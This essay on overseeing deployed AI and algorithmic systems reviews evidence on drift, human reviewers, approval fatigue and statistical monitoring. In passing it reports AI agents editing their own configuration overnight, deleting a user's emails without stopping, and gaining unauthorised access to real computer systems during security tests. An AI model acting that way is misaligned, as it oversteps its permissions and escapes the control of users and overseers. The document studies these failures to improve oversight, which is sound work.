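Hundreds of US hospitals had installed Epic's sepsis model by the time a 2021 evaluation found that it performed worse in use than its developer had reported. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it produced alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated in time, the group for whom an alert would have been most useful.

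Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The study is also weaker evidence for the second premise than it may seem, because it did not find that the model had got worse over time. Much of the gap came from the two definitions of sepsis, and a test with a better definition might have revealed the problem before release. The study does show that a developer's test result may not hold where people use the system.

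The COVID-19 pandemic provides better evidence of change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Within about three weeks, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts increased by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained about the number of alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020. The study did not measure whether the alerts were accurate. Many of the additional alerts may have been justified, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with sicker patients on average.

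Not every change affects a model, and it is difficult to predict which ones will. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025), a study of hospital data, found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage. It did find shifts at another hospital after changes in how often staff ordered two other blood tests. An engineer guessing in advance would probably have worried about the new test and ignored the ordering habits. The study also found that models developed at university hospitals worked at community hospitals, but not vice versa.

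In 2022, Epic released a second version of its model, which hospitals could adjust to their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new version scored 0.82 to 0.92, while the original scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 points and another at 37. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could therefore miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts. Even at the right threshold, 74% to 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

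Some systems also change themselves. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, discuss AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and keep producing new behaviour. They cite a report of one such agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. Its users noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Sheth and colleagues argue that verifying the safety of such a system once is not enough, because its behaviour today may not represent its behaviour next month. The benefits tool cannot rewrite itself, but claimants can change what they enter. If they learn that round numbers rarely get flagged, more of them will round their income.

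The second premise therefore seems well supported, although the most famous example is not the best one.

### Harms that appear only in use

The third premise combines two claims, and the one about adding up decisions is easy to overstate. Some harms that appear only across many decisions can still be found before release. Engineers could have found the tool's 4% error rate for people with irregular hours, for example, by comparing groups in the test data.

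Other harms depend on how people respond to the system. For example, Wong and colleagues point out that even accurate pandemic alerts can be disruptive when staff and equipment are short. If the benefits tool flags 300 claims a day and the caseworkers have time to check 200, a test can predict the 300 flags but not whether the caseworkers will work faster and read less, or leave 100 families waiting. The harm from the cleaner's unpaid rent also depends on how long the office takes to correct its mistake and how patient her landlord is.

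The harm also depends on how widely the tool is used. A wrong flag in one office affects someone's claim there, but if every office in the country uses the tool, the same person may get the same wrong flag after moving to another city. The company could anticipate this but could not measure it in a test at one office. A trial with real caseworkers and claimants would reveal some of these harms earlier, though it would already be a small deployment.

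### Whether anyone would notice and be able to act

None of this shows that continued oversight works. At the University of Michigan, nurses noticed the additional alerts within weeks and the hospital could switch them off, so both remaining premises held. But the same hospital's evaluation of the model's accuracy appeared only in 2021, three years after Epic released the model. Many organisations kept the original version, which suggests that publishing a model's faults does not end its use.

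It is also uncertain how often a caseworker would recognise a wrong flag among hundreds of correct ones, or how quickly an analyst could tell a real change in the error rate from chance. Even if they noticed a problem, they might not have the authority or the technical means to step in.

### Does monitoring excuse early release?

Critics could object that the argument gives companies an excuse to release a system early and rely on monitoring to find the rare failures that tests can never rule out. Companies have to pay for testing before the product earns any income, but they can promise monitoring for later and then cut the monitoring budget. The public would also bear the risk. Waymo's safety record is good, but the company could only establish it by putting driverless cars on public roads.

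The incentive is real, but the conclusion does not follow. The limits of testing are a reason to expect some failures after release, but they do not justify accepting more of them. With 1,000 clean tests instead of 10,000, the upper bound on wrongly closed claims rises from three a day to 30. Before she approves the tool, the director of the office can ask for this upper bound and find out who would have to deal with the 30 closed claims. Monitoring is also much less useful if nobody has tested the system properly. The analyst can recognise a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% only because she knows it used to be 1%.

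Sheth and colleagues would go further for AI systems that keep changing their own behaviour. They doubt that existing safety frameworks are sufficient, and they want researchers to address the risks before further development and large-scale deployment. This seems right for such systems but would be too strict for the benefits tool.

One practical answer is to release a system in stages. The office could begin with 100 claims a day, which would limit the damage from an unexpected fault. But a failure that affects one claim in 10,000 would then occur only once every 100 working days on average. A staged release therefore delays the discovery of rare failures, and the office should not treat a first month without failures as proof that the system has none.

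### Harm that nobody can undo

Another objection is that monitoring comes too late to prevent irreversible harm. If a family loses its home because the tool stopped its benefits, even perfect monitoring can only record the loss afterwards.

This objection is correct for the first family affected. Monitoring can still protect the next family, but that helps little if a single failure would be catastrophic. Preventing the first harm requires what Manheim and Homewood call control, such as a rule that payments continue during checks. Designers have to build this in before release. If they cannot, and the possible harm is severe enough, it may be right not to release the system.

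Someone who watches an AI system closely may also be unable to stop the harm. Sheth and colleagues describe an AI agent that began deleting a user's emails after losing an earlier instruction to ask for confirmation. The user noticed but could not stop it remotely, so a working stop button would have helped more than better monitoring.

A system can cause harm before its release, contrary to the assumption behind both objections. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The incidents happened during security tests of the kind the company regularly runs before release. The models' instructions presented the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

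Anthropic had reported three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), after reviewing about 141,000 test runs. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. It did not find the fourth, from January, until August. At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. In September it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

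Anthropic's pre-release safety checks had given no warning of behaviour this serious. The company had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real. It has since added such exercises, but expects that other gaps remain. It also now uses monitors that halt a test if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

Test environments therefore need oversight too. Suppose the software company tests the benefits tool on copies of old claims, but someone has left the test computer connected to the office's payment system. A wrong flag could then stop a real payment, weeks before anyone has approved the tool. Someone with the power to stop the test should check for such connections before the first run and watch the test while it runs.

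## Checking individual outputs while the system is in use

Continued oversight can prevent harm only if somebody notices a wrong output in time. At the benefits office, whether a caseworker does so depends partly on when she looks at the claim and how many others she has to look at that day.

### Approving, watching and sampling

If a caseworker reviews every decision before it takes effect, she can prevent any mistake she recognises, whether the tool has flagged a sound claim or cleared a faulty one. But every claimant has to wait for her, including the 99% whose claims the tool handled correctly.

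If caseworkers were on the loop, stepping in only to cancel a decision, most people would get their money on time, but the caseworkers could prevent mistakes only in claims they opened before the deadline. If they had time for 2,000 of the 10,000 claims and picked them at random, about 80 of the day's 100 mistakes would take effect unseen. People who watch a system therefore need something to direct their attention, such as a warning about unusual claims.

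The office could also let every decision take effect and check a random sample the next day. This is too late to prevent the mistakes in the sample, although the office may still be able to restore a stopped payment before the rent is due. A sample is more useful for estimating how often the tool makes mistakes, which is the starting point for statistical monitoring. The sample has to be large enough, since 200 claims have a 13% chance of containing no mistakes. It also has to include cleared claims, because an office that rechecks only flagged claims would miss any faulty ones the tool cleared. If a second person rechecks claims without knowing what the first caseworker decided, the office can also learn how good its caseworkers are.

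### Reviewing 10,000 claims a day

Suppose the office chooses to have its caseworkers approve every decision. They recognise 70% of the tool's mistakes and wrongly object to 5% of its correct decisions. They therefore catch 70 of the day's 100 mistakes, miss 30, and object to 495 of the 9,900 correct decisions. Only 70 of their 565 objections, about 12%, are right.

The share is so low, even though these caseworkers are careful, because the tool makes 99 correct decisions for every wrong one. If caseworkers object to even a small percentage of the correct decisions, those needless objections far outnumber the tool's mistakes.

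An objection should therefore lead to a second, more thorough look. If the office simply reverses the tool's decision each time, it corrects 70 mistakes but makes 495 new ones. It then has 525 wrong decisions at the end of the day, compared with 100 if nobody had reviewed anything. Gaube and colleagues use the term *synergy* for cases where people and an AI system together do better than either would alone. They consider this more demanding than catching errors, which in turn is more demanding than taking over when the system fails.

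At two minutes a claim, the review takes 333 hours a day, which would occupy about 42 full-time people. If the second look takes ten minutes, the 565 objections require another 12 people. Whether the tool still saves any work depends on how long caseworkers used to spend on a claim.

The office could save most of this effort by reviewing only the flags. Suppose the tool flags 300 claims a day, 80 of them wrongly, and its other 20 mistakes are faulty claims it cleared. The same caseworkers would catch 56 of the wrong flags and object to 11 of the 220 correct ones, so 84% of their objections would be right. The first look would take ten hours instead of 333. They would miss 44 mistakes instead of 30, including all 20 wrongly cleared claims. That seems a good trade if the office mainly wants to protect people from losing their income, and a worse one if it mainly wants to prevent fraud. Sterz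 and colleagues list such preselection among the features that can help reviewers, but whoever designs it also decides which kinds of mistakes go unchecked.

### Ability and threshold

A caseworker's catch rate of 70% depends on how well she can tell wrong decisions from correct ones and on how suspicious she has to be before she objects. *Signal detection theory* separates these two factors. In an example from the Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*, overlooking a cancer in a mammogram is a *miss*, and reporting cancer where there is none is a *false alarm*. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

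Imagine that each decision gives the caseworker an impression of how likely it is to be wrong. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look suspicious too, so the two groups overlap. Her *sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Her *threshold* is the level of suspicion at which she objects. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, then

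d′ = z(share of wrong decisions caught) − z(share of correct decisions objected to)

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For 70% and 5%, this gives 0.52 − (−1.64), or about 2.2. The same sensitivity leads to very different results at different thresholds:

| Threshold for objecting | Mistakes caught (of 100) | Needless objections (of 9,900) | Share of objections that are right |
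|---|---|---|---|
| High | 44 | 99 | 31% |
| Medium | 70 | 495 | 12% |
| Low | 90 | about 1,855 | 5% |

A manager who tells caseworkers to be more careful may only lower their threshold for questioning a decision, without making them better at recognising a wrong one. They will catch more mistakes but also bother more people whose claims were fine. If the manager complains about delays, caseworkers will bother fewer people but miss more mistakes, and they will be no better at recognising them.

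The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A low threshold makes sense if a miss leaves a family without rent and a needless objection takes ten minutes of work. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the office has to raise sensitivity. With a d′ of 3, the caseworkers could still catch 70 mistakes but would make only about 66 needless objections. Better information might raise sensitivity part of the way. In the case of the cleaner whose March payslip did not match her form, a note that the form asks for a yearly average could have been enough.

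An interface's design can also change the threshold unintentionally. If approving a flag takes one click but objecting requires a written explanation, caseworkers will probably object less, however well they can judge the claim. Benk and Miller (2026) suggest using signal detection to find out whether an interface has this effect.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight, all concerning the overseer. *Causal power* means she can make a real difference, for example by cancelling a flag. She lacks it if the stop button doesn't work or her office ignores her objections. *Epistemic access* means she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. She does not need to know everything about the tool.

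*Self-control* means she can decide what to do and then do it. Exhaustion or work too dull to hold anyone's attention can take this away. Finally, she needs *fitting intentions*, meaning she wants to reduce the risk while considering the interests of the others involved. A caseworker who only wants to empty the queue before five o'clock may do little good, even if she has all the power and knowledge she needs.

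According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for the result, which affects whom an office can fairly blame. They regard effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. The conditions can therefore help an office work out why a review fails, but the office has to test its caseworkers to find out in advance whether they know enough.

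Ordinary features of office work can undermine the conditions. Time pressure limits what a caseworker can find out. In extreme cases it also removes her causal power, because the chance to intervene passes before she can react. Role conflicts can give her the wrong intentions, for example if her bonus depends on how many claims she completes. Making her accountable may keep her attentive, but if she has to file a report on every objection, she may let doubtful flags stand.

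Automation bias is harder to remove because it is partly reasonable. If the tool is right 99% of the time, a busy caseworker has good reason to focus on other work, and after months without a visible mistake she may stop checking. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, a person does nothing because the system gave no alert, as when a caseworker ignores an obviously faulty claim that the tool cleared. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice despite evidence against it.

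A caseworker who sees the tool's flag before reviewing the case tends to notice whatever supports it. Sterz and colleagues expect that it would help her to form her own view before seeing the tool's answer, though people seem to like systems less when they have to think about a case first.

### How well people review

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found problems with each approach. Agencies can get around the restrictions by adding a person who approves everything. Emphasising discretion assumes that people know when to override a system, and the documents that require "meaningful" involvement never define the term precisely.

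Most of the research Green reviewed suggests that people are bad at checking individual outputs. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, and many judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. However, staff at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

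Green concluded that people cannot reliably provide the protection that these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable. The first conclusion is hard to dismiss because the evidence covers a range of settings. But Green uses "human oversight" only for judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. The findings therefore weaken the case for relying on caseworkers to approve flags, but provide little evidence about the value of checking samples or reviewing the tool every month.

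The European Commission's Joint Research Centre later tested professionals directly. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 people add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The researchers used the results to build models that predicted how well each person would do. The "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" version used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

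The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. One group had no AI support, another had the fair model and a third had the generic one. The professionals knew which kind of model they had, and the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. They followed the two models equally often. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

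The advice still affected whom they chose. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the generic model they discriminated against women instead. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias based on nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low rate of agreement as *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow an algorithm, rather than automation bias. This is compatible with the research on people who trust machines too much, since in signal detection terms both can occur. A person's threshold for objecting is too high if she has automation bias and too low if she has algorithm aversion, and neither tendency helps her distinguish good advice from bad.

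The experiment is weaker evidence about people's ability to recognise discrimination. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose did well, and the generic model was slightly better at predicting this. In the hiring task it was 91% accurate and the fair model 85%, although the researchers did not test either on separate data. Some participants may have noticed the discrimination and still chosen the applicant they expected to earn them more. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, which fits this explanation. If so, the main problem was their intentions, and clearer explanations on the screen would not have solved it. The volunteers also wanted better guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

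### Skills that fade without practice

Reviewing outputs may itself make a good reviewer worse. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its human operator is to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi write that "oversight degrades the overseer" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which applies Bainbridge's argument to current AI systems.

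This could happen in the benefits office. Caseworkers who used to assess every claim themselves have learned what a genuine mistake looks like. Once the tool does the routine assessments, they practise less and no longer follow individual cases closely. When the tool fails on an unusual claim, they then have to judge the kind of case that requires the most skill. They practise even less as the tool improves, and caseworkers who join after it is introduced may never acquire the skill.

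If Bainbridge was right, sensitivity can change over time, so an office that measures a catch rate of 70% in the tool's first month can't assume the same rate in its third year.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research that links extended use of AI to weaker analytical thinking and less vigilance. Some of this research relies on self-reports, and they describe a finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI as initial evidence, so the long-term size of the effect is uncertain. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a plan with many steps. This is a good reason to expect overseeing an agent to be harder, though it does not prove that people can't learn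 to do it.

One suggested remedy is for people to do the underlying task regularly without AI. Caseworkers could assess a few claims a week by hand before the tool does. This would maintain their skill and give the office independent answers to compare with the tool's.

### Approving what AI agents do

Coding agents, which write and change software, may ask the user for permission before taking an action such as running a command. The user is then in the loop for each step, perhaps hundreds of times a day. Mitchell and colleagues call the result *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also point out that the user has to supervise the agent while using it to finish her own work, a role conflict like that of a caseworker with a target to meet.

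*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. The high approval rate does not by itself prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most of the commands were probably safe.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

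An automated check, which uses an AI classifier to assess each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People stopped only six that it would have allowed, so using both kinds of review would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result. It used the result to justify replacing most permission prompts with the automated check, and customers like to work without interruptions. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. But the stakes were as low at the start of a session as at the end, so low stakes do not easily explain why performance fell so far. A bigger problem is that Anthropic did not report how many safe commands the automated check blocked in this test, since a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The experiment is good evidence that people review routine prompts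 badly, but weaker evidence of how well the automated check works.

The automated check can fail. When Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked it with synthetic examples, it missed 12% of the attacks. After Anthropic improved it, it still missed 7%. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some cases where an agent exceeded its authority after receiving deliberately ambiguous instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

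### From approving to interrupting

People who use agents a lot seem to move away from approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

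Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, moving from being in the loop to being on the loop. That interpretation is plausible, but the interruptions do not show that anyone was watching for harm. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also found that on complex tasks the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Such questions are useful but should not be the only safeguard, because an agent may fail to ask when it most needs to.

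Developers' own accounts suggest that care in reviewing an agent's code does not carry over to approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among the other developers, 67% did so, and the difference was not statistically significant. An action can do damage that never appears in the code, for instance by deleting data or exposing a password.

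Knowing about the dangers did not seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions. The survey used self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, so it cannot show that awareness makes anyone careless. Still, it gives an office little reason to expect that warning people about automation bias will prevent it.

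Besides fatigue, unclear prompts can make user review fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had not made clear what would happen. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. Even a user who reads that prompt carefully lacks what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often approval works.

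A long series of approvals does not prove that a user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, attributes some repeated approvals to habit, fatigue and pressure to deliver. This should worry developers who use approvals to train their models. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which tired people approve outputs that sound confident and are easy to skim, and models learn to produce more of them. This would make later outputs harder to review, though they present the loop as a possibility rather than something they have observed.

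Agents could ask fewer, better questions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which the user approves a whole plan instead of every step. Anthropic's figures fit this idea, since people rejected plans 13 times as often as individual actions, although some of those rejections were surely about taste, not safety. However, approving a plan does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could undo an action, so that people can save their attention for the deletions and payments they cannot reverse.

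### Institutional oversight or better-designed review

Green draws the more radical conclusion that, because people have a poor record as reviewers, governments should stop treating a human reviewer as the main safeguard and move to *institutional oversight*, which has two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and provide evidence that the planned human review works. The public would then review this justification democratically, and the agency could not use the algorithm until the justification had passed. In the benefits office, the director could no longer answer every doubt about the tool by saying that a caseworker has the final word.

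Researchers who study interfaces and work design believe the reviewer's job can be improved. In workshops by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. They also wanted a clear role, more insight into how the system reached its grades, a chance to contribute meaningfully, and contact with other reviewers.

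Faas and colleagues turned these wishes into advice for designers, drawing on research into what makes jobs stimulating and their demands tolerable. The advice is sensible, since bored reviewers are unlikely to review well. But the workshops covered how people experienced the task and what they wanted from it, so they cannot show that a more satisfying job leads to fewer missed errors.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better screens will not be enough. Besides asking reviewers to record their own opinion first, they recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits from an approval. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the Joint Research Centre's experiment, similarly calls for a system that combines technical measures, training and clear guidelines instead of relying on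 individuals.

The two sides disagree less than it may seem, and mostly about how much improvement to expect in human review. Green does not want to abolish such review, and an agency that had to prove its review works would need the research that interface designers do. Green found that the measures people had tried did not work consistently. Sterz and colleagues also call the evidence mixed, but they point to cases in which operators caught a system's errors and to training that shows people such errors in advance.

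An office can test its own caseworkers without settling this question in general. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments, which take a lot of resources. A single office could run a small experiment. Over a month, it could plant 100 claims with known mistakes in the queue, a method that Mitchell and colleagues also recommend, and make sure that none leads to a real payment. If the caseworkers caught 70, their true catch rate for mistakes of that kind would probably lie between 60% and 78%. To complete the calculation, the office would also need to count their objections to claims it knows to be correct.

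Planted mistakes test only for faults that somebody has thought of. They are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and a manager could misuse the results to rank staff. Even so, the office would learn how well its caseworkers catch such mistakes, which it can't learn from a policy document. If they caught only 14 out of 100, as Anthropic's testers did, their approval would be no reason to trust the tool. The office would then have to give them fewer claims and better information and test them again, or keep paying people whose claims are flagged while it checks the flags. If it could do neither, it would have to return to Green's first question, whether it should use the tool at all.

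## Monitoring system behaviour and its outcomes

A caseworker who reviews flagged claims one at a time can reject a wrong flag, but she cannot see that the tool is making twice as many mistakes as it did last month. Someone has to collect results from many claims and compare them with what is normal. Even an exact count of mistakes doesn't show what happened to the claimants. Finding that out takes other evidence and usually more time.

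Methods for monitoring AI systems after release are not well settled. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards institute NIST, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants widely agreed that deployed systems need monitoring, but were often unsure what to measure, how to measure it and which tools to trust. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six kinds. At the benefits office, these would cover whether the tool still flags the right claims, whether it stays online, how caseworkers work with it, whether outsiders can trick it, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects people's lives on a large scale.

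### From a log to an alert

Behaviour monitoring starts with a log. For each claim, the office records what the tool received, the score it gave, whether it flagged or cleared the claim, the software version, and what the caseworker did, including any override and the reason for it. Running old claims through the tool again can't replace the log, because the company may have updated the tool since, and a tool built on a language model can give different answers to the same claim.

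Parts of the log are often stored in different places. The software company may hold the scores, the office's case system the overrides, and the payment system the date payments stopped. Rao and colleagues list such fragmented logging as a known barrier. A claim number shared by all three systems would solve much of the problem here, but not for AI agents whose work is spread over many machines.

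The office then chooses its measures. It should count wrong flags, which cost claimants their income, separately from wrongly cleared claims, which cost the public money, rather than combine them in a single error rate. Other measures need no re-examination and are available the same day, such as the share of claims the tool flags and the share of flags that caseworkers cancel. If the tool flags 3% of claims on Monday and 5% on Tuesday, either the tool or the claims have changed, but nobody knows yet which. A fall in cancelled flags could mean that the flags have improved or that caseworkers have stopped checking them.

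Workshop participants warned of two problems in choosing measures. Under *Goodhart's law*, a measure loses its meaning once people are under pressure to improve it. If the company's fee depends on a low share of cancelled flags, someone will eventually make flags harder to cancel. The *streetlight effect* is the habit of searching where data are easy to find. An example is an office that examines only flagged claims because flags produce paperwork.

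The office then sets a baseline, which is the normal level of a measure, and a threshold, the level at which someone has to investigate. The test before release supplies a first baseline, but the office should check it against real claims from the first few weeks. The test result also has a margin of error. If engineers found 100 mistakes in 10,000 test claims, the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. The office needs a new baseline after a major update.

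To measure the tool's current error rate, the office draws a random sample of flagged and cleared claims and has people re-examine them, far more carefully than in an ordinary review. The caseworkers in the earlier example, who recognise 70% of mistakes and object to 5% of correct decisions, would raise about 57 objections in a sample of 1,000 claims, and only seven would concern real mistakes. If the tool's error rate doubled, they would raise 63, a difference too small to distinguish from ordinary weekly variation. It would be better for two people to judge each claim without knowing the tool's answer and for a third to settle their disagreements.

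When a measure crosses its threshold, an analyst investigates. She should start with mundane explanations, such as a field missing from the log or a new re-examiner with stricter standards, and then check whether the company has updated the tool, whether different people are claiming, and whether the rules have changed. Some workshop participants said the plan was unclear once monitoring had found an anomaly. This is partly because it may be unclear who has the authority to act, but an analyst will also lose time without a list of things to check.

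### Two kinds of drift

Drift can affect the claims that arrive or the correct answers to them. In symbols, the chance of receiving a claim with features x whose correct answer is y is

P(x) × P(y | x)

where P(x) is how common such claims are and P(y | x) is the chance that y is the right answer for them. A change in P(x) is *data drift*, and a change in P(y | x) is *concept drift*.

Suppose a large warehouse opens nearby and the share of claimants with irregular hours rises from 20% to 40%, a change in inputs known as data drift. The tool still gets 4% of their claims wrong and 0.25% of everyone else's, but its overall error rate rises from 1% to 1.75% because it now receives more of the claims it handles badly.

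A new savings rule can cause concept drift. A claimant reports the same savings, income and rent as last year, but a claim that was sound under the old rule is now faulty. The tool wrongly clears it because the figures haven't changed.

The office can detect data drift without knowing any correct answers. It only has to compare this month's forms with last month's, which a computer can do every night, though these comparisons also flag many harmless changes. Concept drift, by contrast, may leave the forms exactly as they were, so the office can find it only by establishing the correct answers for some recent claims or by reading the new law.

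The remedies also differ. After the warehouse opens, the company needs more training examples from people with irregular hours, but its old records remain valid. Training the tool on the old records after the savings rules change would lead it to give wrong answers.

Real cases often combine data drift and concept drift. TRENDS Research's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a credit-scoring model that was trained on people's finances from before the COVID-19 pandemic and misjudges them afterwards. The paper treats this as data drift, but a missed payment in 2020 may also have revealed less about a borrower than one in 2019, which would be concept drift. The paper also describes *context drift*, in which the meaning of an output changes because the institution around it has changed. If the benefits office began to use flags to decide whose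 home to inspect, the tool's error rate would stay the same, but each wrong flag would do more harm.

### A control chart for the benefits tool

Even if nothing changes, the number of mistakes in a random sample varies from week to week. A *control chart*, which factories have used for about a century, helps separate this ordinary variation from a real change. The office plots each week's count and investigates when the count passes a limit it would rarely exceed by chance.

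Suppose the office carefully re-examines 1,000 of the week's 50,000 claims. At the baseline of 1%, it expects ten mistakes. The standard deviation, written σ (sigma), measures how far the count typically strays from ten:

σ = √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.15

The usual limit is three standard deviations above the expected number, which gives 10 + 3 × 3.15, or about 19.4. The alarm therefore sounds at 20 mistakes. Lowering the limit to 17, about two standard deviations above the expected number, would make the chart more sensitive.

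| True error rate | Expected mistakes in 1,000 claims | Chance of an alarm each week, limit of 20 | Chance of an alarm each week, limit of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 10 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1.5% | 15 | 12% | 34% |
| 2% | 20 | 53% | 78% |

With the limit at 20, the office would get a false alarm about once every six years. If the error rate doubled, the alarm would sound in about half of all weeks, so the office would usually know within two or three weeks. A rise to 1.5% is much harder to detect. The alarm would take about eight weeks on average to sound, and the tool would make 2,000 extra mistakes in that time.

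Lowering the limit to 17 would let the office detect a rise to 1.5% sooner, after about three weeks on average, but it would also produce a false alarm roughly every nine months. That seems a small burden if an investigation takes an analyst two days, and a larger one if every alarm means suspending the tool.

The office could also add up four weeks of results. It would expect 40 mistakes among 4,000 claims, and the three-sigma limit would be 59. If the error rate rose to 1.5%, the four-week total would have a 57% chance of passing the limit, while four separate weekly counts would have only a 41% chance of producing at least one alarm. A sudden doubling of the error rate might go unnoticed for longer on the four-week chart alone, so it makes sense to keep both charts.

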